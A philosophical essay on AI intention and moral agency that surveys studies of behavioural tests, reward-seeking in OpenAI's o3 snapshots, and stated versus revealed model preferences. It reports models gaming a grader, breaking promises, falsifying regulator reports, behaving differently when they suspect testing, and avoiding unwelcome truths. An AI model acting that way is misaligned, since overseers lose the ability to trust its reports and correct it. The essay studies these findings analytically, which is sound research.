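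Ward and colleagues object that, under the earlier definition, an agent can intend something it has no power over. They describe an algorithm that chooses videos to keep people watching. Its best result would be a user who falls asleep with the app running. It can't bring that about, but under the earlier definition it still intends it. The objection is good if the question is what an agent caused on purpose. But the willing bystander whose patient dies was still trying to save him, and she deserves credit for trying. For deciding who deserves that credit, the earlier definition seems closer to what we want.

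Both definitions also depend on how someone describes the situation. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a trolley that will stop before killing five people only if it hits a man on a side track. Whoever diverts the trolley intends the collision but not the man's death if we treat these as separate events, and intends the death if we treat them as one. Bennett raised the same difficulty about the terror bomber, and stating the definitions mathematically doesn't remove it.

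### What passes the test

The passenger who knocked the switch fails the test, as he should, because he would have swung his bag the same way if the traveller's survival had been guaranteed. Both bystanders pass, even if the airport pays the second man whenever the stranger lives, because neither would have a reason to fetch the AED if the stranger were certain to survive. To tell them apart, we have to guarantee the money instead, since the man would then walk on and the woman would still run for the AED.

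A very simple program also passes. The device in the example needs only to multiply two chances by 10, subtract 1 from one of the results, and pick the larger number. Ward and colleagues also have a version of the test that relies only on whether a system behaves differently once we guarantee an outcome. They admit that this version covers "a very broad range of systems". A thermostat, for example, stops heating a room that is already warm. They answer that the test suits a system better the more closely it resembles a rational agent that adapts to changes around it.

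That makes the test more discriminating, but passing it still can't be enough for moral agency. The engineers chose the value of 10, and the device can't consider whether a life is worth more than that, or why it is worth anything. If passing were enough, the device would earn praise under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition. On that definition, an agent earns praise only for an outcome it intended, and the score starts from how much its action raised the chance of that outcome compared with doing nothing. The device raised the chance of survival by 0.5, so it would score at least 0.5. The two bystanders would get the same score if they ran the same risks, because the formula leaves out why they wanted the stranger to survive.

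Ward and colleagues tried the behavioural test on real systems. One was a program that other researchers had trained to play a video game by rewarding it for collecting a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was instead directly in front of the program, the program still carried on to the end. Collecting the coin therefore wasn't a sufficient reason for its run. A second program, trained with coins in many different places, did change course.

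They also tested GPT-4, a language model from 2023. A user wrote that he might be having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency services and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get him to seek help.

The test worked less well in another case. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied mechanically, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives. More plausibly, the added sentence either alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The test works only if we can guarantee one outcome without changing anything else, which is difficult when we can only do so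 by telling the model something.

### Two ends behind the same good conduct

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way round this problem. They studied reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores a model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it believes the grader rewards. Models of both kinds behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want, just as the two bystanders do when the airport pays.

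To separate them, the researchers changed what a model believed about the grader. They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer double ones, and the other copy's documents swapped these preferences. If each copy then tends to write in the style it believes the grader likes, the grader's preferences influence the model more than the users' do.

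The two preferences must conflict for the design to work. In early trials, the researchers described only one party's preference, and models inferred that the others must share it. A model that wrote what the grader liked might then have been trying to please the users. They also avoided simply stating the grader's preference in a prompt, because a capable model might disbelieve the statement or recognise that it was being tested.

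They checked the method on three models they had trained to please a known party: the grader, the users, or the leadership of OpenAI. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party every time. On three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers put this down to weak training of that model. Their explanation is plausible, but the result is still a reason not to treat the method as infallible.

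They then applied it to four snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model, taken at different points in a training run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the later snapshots sided more with the grader. Their choices changed much less in conflicts between the other parties, such as users against OpenAI's leadership.

One task tested honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then finds that it can't finish the job without it. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while the leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each group broke the promise.

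| Snapshot | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The copies that produced the 9% figure believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished, so they weren't being honest out of loyalty to their developers. They also didn't seem to value honesty much for its own sake, since copies of the same snapshot broke the promise in most cases when they believed the grader wanted that. Although the late snapshot would seem fairly trustworthy from the 9% alone, it resembles Kant's shopkeeper, who is honest only because it is good for business.

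The result shows that training can give a system an aim its makers didn't choose for it, and in that limited sense the aim is the system's own. A faulty AED also does things that nobody intended, but it doesn't redirect its efforts when it learns what somebody will reward. The result doesn't show what the model's final end is, because Højmark and colleagues deliberately define reward-seeking to include both a model that seeks the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks it as a means, for instance to avoid being changed. It also concerns unfinished versions of one model, on particular kinds of task.

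An agent can have an aim that nobody chose without having considered whether the aim is good. In one record of its reasoning, a copy of the late snapshot recalled that the leadership treated any broken commitment as a failure, predicted that the grader would fail an honest answer, and broke its promise. It weighed one party's preference against another's, but nothing in the record suggests that it asked whether the supervisor was entitled to the truth. The experiment gives no evidence that the model is more than what Frankfurt calls a wanton, an agent that does not care which of its desires move it to act.

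Ordinary tests of conduct are weaker evidence than this experiment because a model may behave differently when it suspects a test, as Anthropic has warned. Its good conduct may then show only what it thinks the testers want. Højmark and colleagues found a model that decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward this.

### Stated preferences

Another way to look for a system's own ends is to ask what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models pairs of outcomes drawn from a set of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and the models had to answer "A" or "B". They then scored each outcome so that the difference between two scores predicted how often a model would choose one over the other.

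A single set of scores can fit a model's answers well only if the answers are reasonably consistent. A model's preferences are circular if it prefers the parrot to the property rights, the property rights to a kayak, and the kayak to the parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were circular, and larger models were generally more consistent. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that the models had acquired value systems in a meaningful sense.

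One objection is that a forced choice produces an answer even from a model with no preference. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compares how 30 models choose between short-term and long-term rewards. It argues that a model is responding to the form of the question if its choice flips when the options are swapped or relabeled from "a" and "b" to "x" and "y". Some models' answers also shifted by more than 20 percentage points when the same choice appeared in a different scenario. To avoid forcing a choice, *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer that they have no preference or that it depends. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) similarly questions whether survey answers about cultural values reveal a property of the model or of the survey.

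Mazeika and colleagues partly allowed for this by asking each question in both orders and combining the answers. A model that always picks the first option is then reasonably counted as indifferent. So wording may explain many apparent preferences, but it doesn't easily explain why larger models rank hundreds of outcomes so consistently.

Another criticism is that the answers have a structure, but not that of a single set of values. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven models to choose repeatedly between pairs of jokes, cities, isotopes and potential victims of a runaway car. One model tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman over the athlete. Such inconsistencies were too large and regular to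 be random noise around a single ranking, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same. Several rankings often predicted the answers better than one, as if the model answered from different points of view on different occasions.

Chawla and colleagues tested fairly small models, and one model's choices about the runaway car did fit a single ranking, so their finding may not apply to the largest systems. The finding also doesn't show that their models lack ends, since people are often torn too. But a person who is torn about whom to save can notice the conflict and try to resolve it, and the experiment gives no evidence that the models did.

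### Preferences that guide action

An agent might rank outcomes with perfect consistency and still do nothing to bring about the ones it prefers. If the willing bystander said that she would rather strangers lived, but never made any effort to help one, we would doubt that their survival was an end of hers. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) looked for this gap between preference and effort in seven language models. They first confirmed that each model had consistent preferences over outcomes such as saving lives in different countries. They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and other texts for a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the text won.

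The models wrote no better for outcomes they ranked high than for outcomes they ranked low. Language-model judges, who didn't know which text was which, preferred the one written for the favoured outcome 51.2% of the time, about what chance would produce. The models could write better, because the judges preferred their text 76.8% of the time when the instructions urged them to make an effort.

Harmful causes did affect the quality of the models' writing. When the sponsor was going to fund something that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, the judges preferred the resulting text to one written for no stated cause only 40.5% of the time. So what is at stake can affect how well a model works, but the models' own rankings didn't predict when it would.

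Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, found more practical preferences by having 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. When models were offered a shorter and a longer version of the same job, they generally chose the shorter one more often if the job was tedious, such as alphabetizing words, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. All 20 avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences.

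The two studies are compatible, because choosing a task is different from working harder at one. A clerk who always leaves the filing until last may not write a better report when someone promises to do the filing for him. Together, the findings suggest that language models are disposed to choose certain activities, but that a model's stated view of how the world should go may have little influence on its work.

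Wang and colleagues argue that training objectives don't easily explain some of these preferences. For example, developers often reward models for doing tedious work, which shouldn't make them avoid it. The models also nearly always preferred "leisure" questions, which the researchers wrote by letting models write freely and then devising questions that would prompt similar texts. This result may show only that models tend to produce the same kinds of text in both settings. Wang and colleagues use "preference" to mean a disposition to choose, and leave aside whether the models enjoy anything.

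A model's aversion to alphabetical lists is an end of its own in the sense that nobody seems to have planned it. But it is more like an appetite than a deliberate choice, and nobody would praise a model for it. The aversion to unwelcome truths is more relevant to moral appraisal. We might call a person a coward if he consistently avoided questions that called for an honest but painful answer. To say the same of a model, we would need to know whether it was avoiding the user's distress, a low score or something else, and we can't tell that from its choices alone.

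### How makers and critics describe these systems

Developers don't always present their systems as mere instruments. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 gives reasons for the conduct Anthropic wants from them, instead of only listing rules. Nobody gives an AED reasons for delivering a shock, but giving reasons makes sense if the recipient can apply them to cases the rules don't cover. That ability is close to what Semler requires of a moral agent.

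But a company might write in this way because doing so produces better behaviour. Its choice of words is evidence only of what it hopes to make. A model could also learn to repeat the reasons, and even act on them, because a grader rewarded it for doing so. The experiment on o3 shows how someone might test for this, by giving one copy of a model the belief that the grader rewards the stated values and another the belief that it rewards ignoring them.

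Rehak (2025), in *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise*, wants the public to think of AI as a tool that humans direct. He holds that an agent needs intentions of its own, an internal representation of its situation, and a moment of conscious decision. He argues that AI systems have none of these because people set their "intentions" from outside and the systems behave deterministically, except for randomness their designers added. When a system doesn't serve its purpose, the manufacturer modifies it, as it would any other tool.

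The case of Diana's Ernie raised a difficulty for the point about outside intentions, since an end can come from somebody else and still belong to the person who pursues it. The point also fits the late snapshot of o3 poorly, because OpenAI set up the training but did not intend the aim that came out of it. The claim that these systems contain no internal representations is even harder to defend. Højmark and colleagues describe research by Anthropic on its Claude Fable 5 model, in which interfering with the model's internal representation of the grader changed what the model did and lowered its score. None of these experiments addresses the separate question of whether any AI system makes conscious decisions.

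Rehak is more persuasive about responsibility. Like Véliz, he worries that treating these systems as agents diverts attention from the companies and authorities behind them. That is a danger even if some of the systems do have aims. In another test, o3 could avoid trouble by falsifying reports to a regulator, and the late snapshot's willingness to do so depended heavily, again, on what it believed the grader rewarded. If a system like that falsified a real report, the first people to question would be those who decided what to reward and those who let it file reports without checking them.
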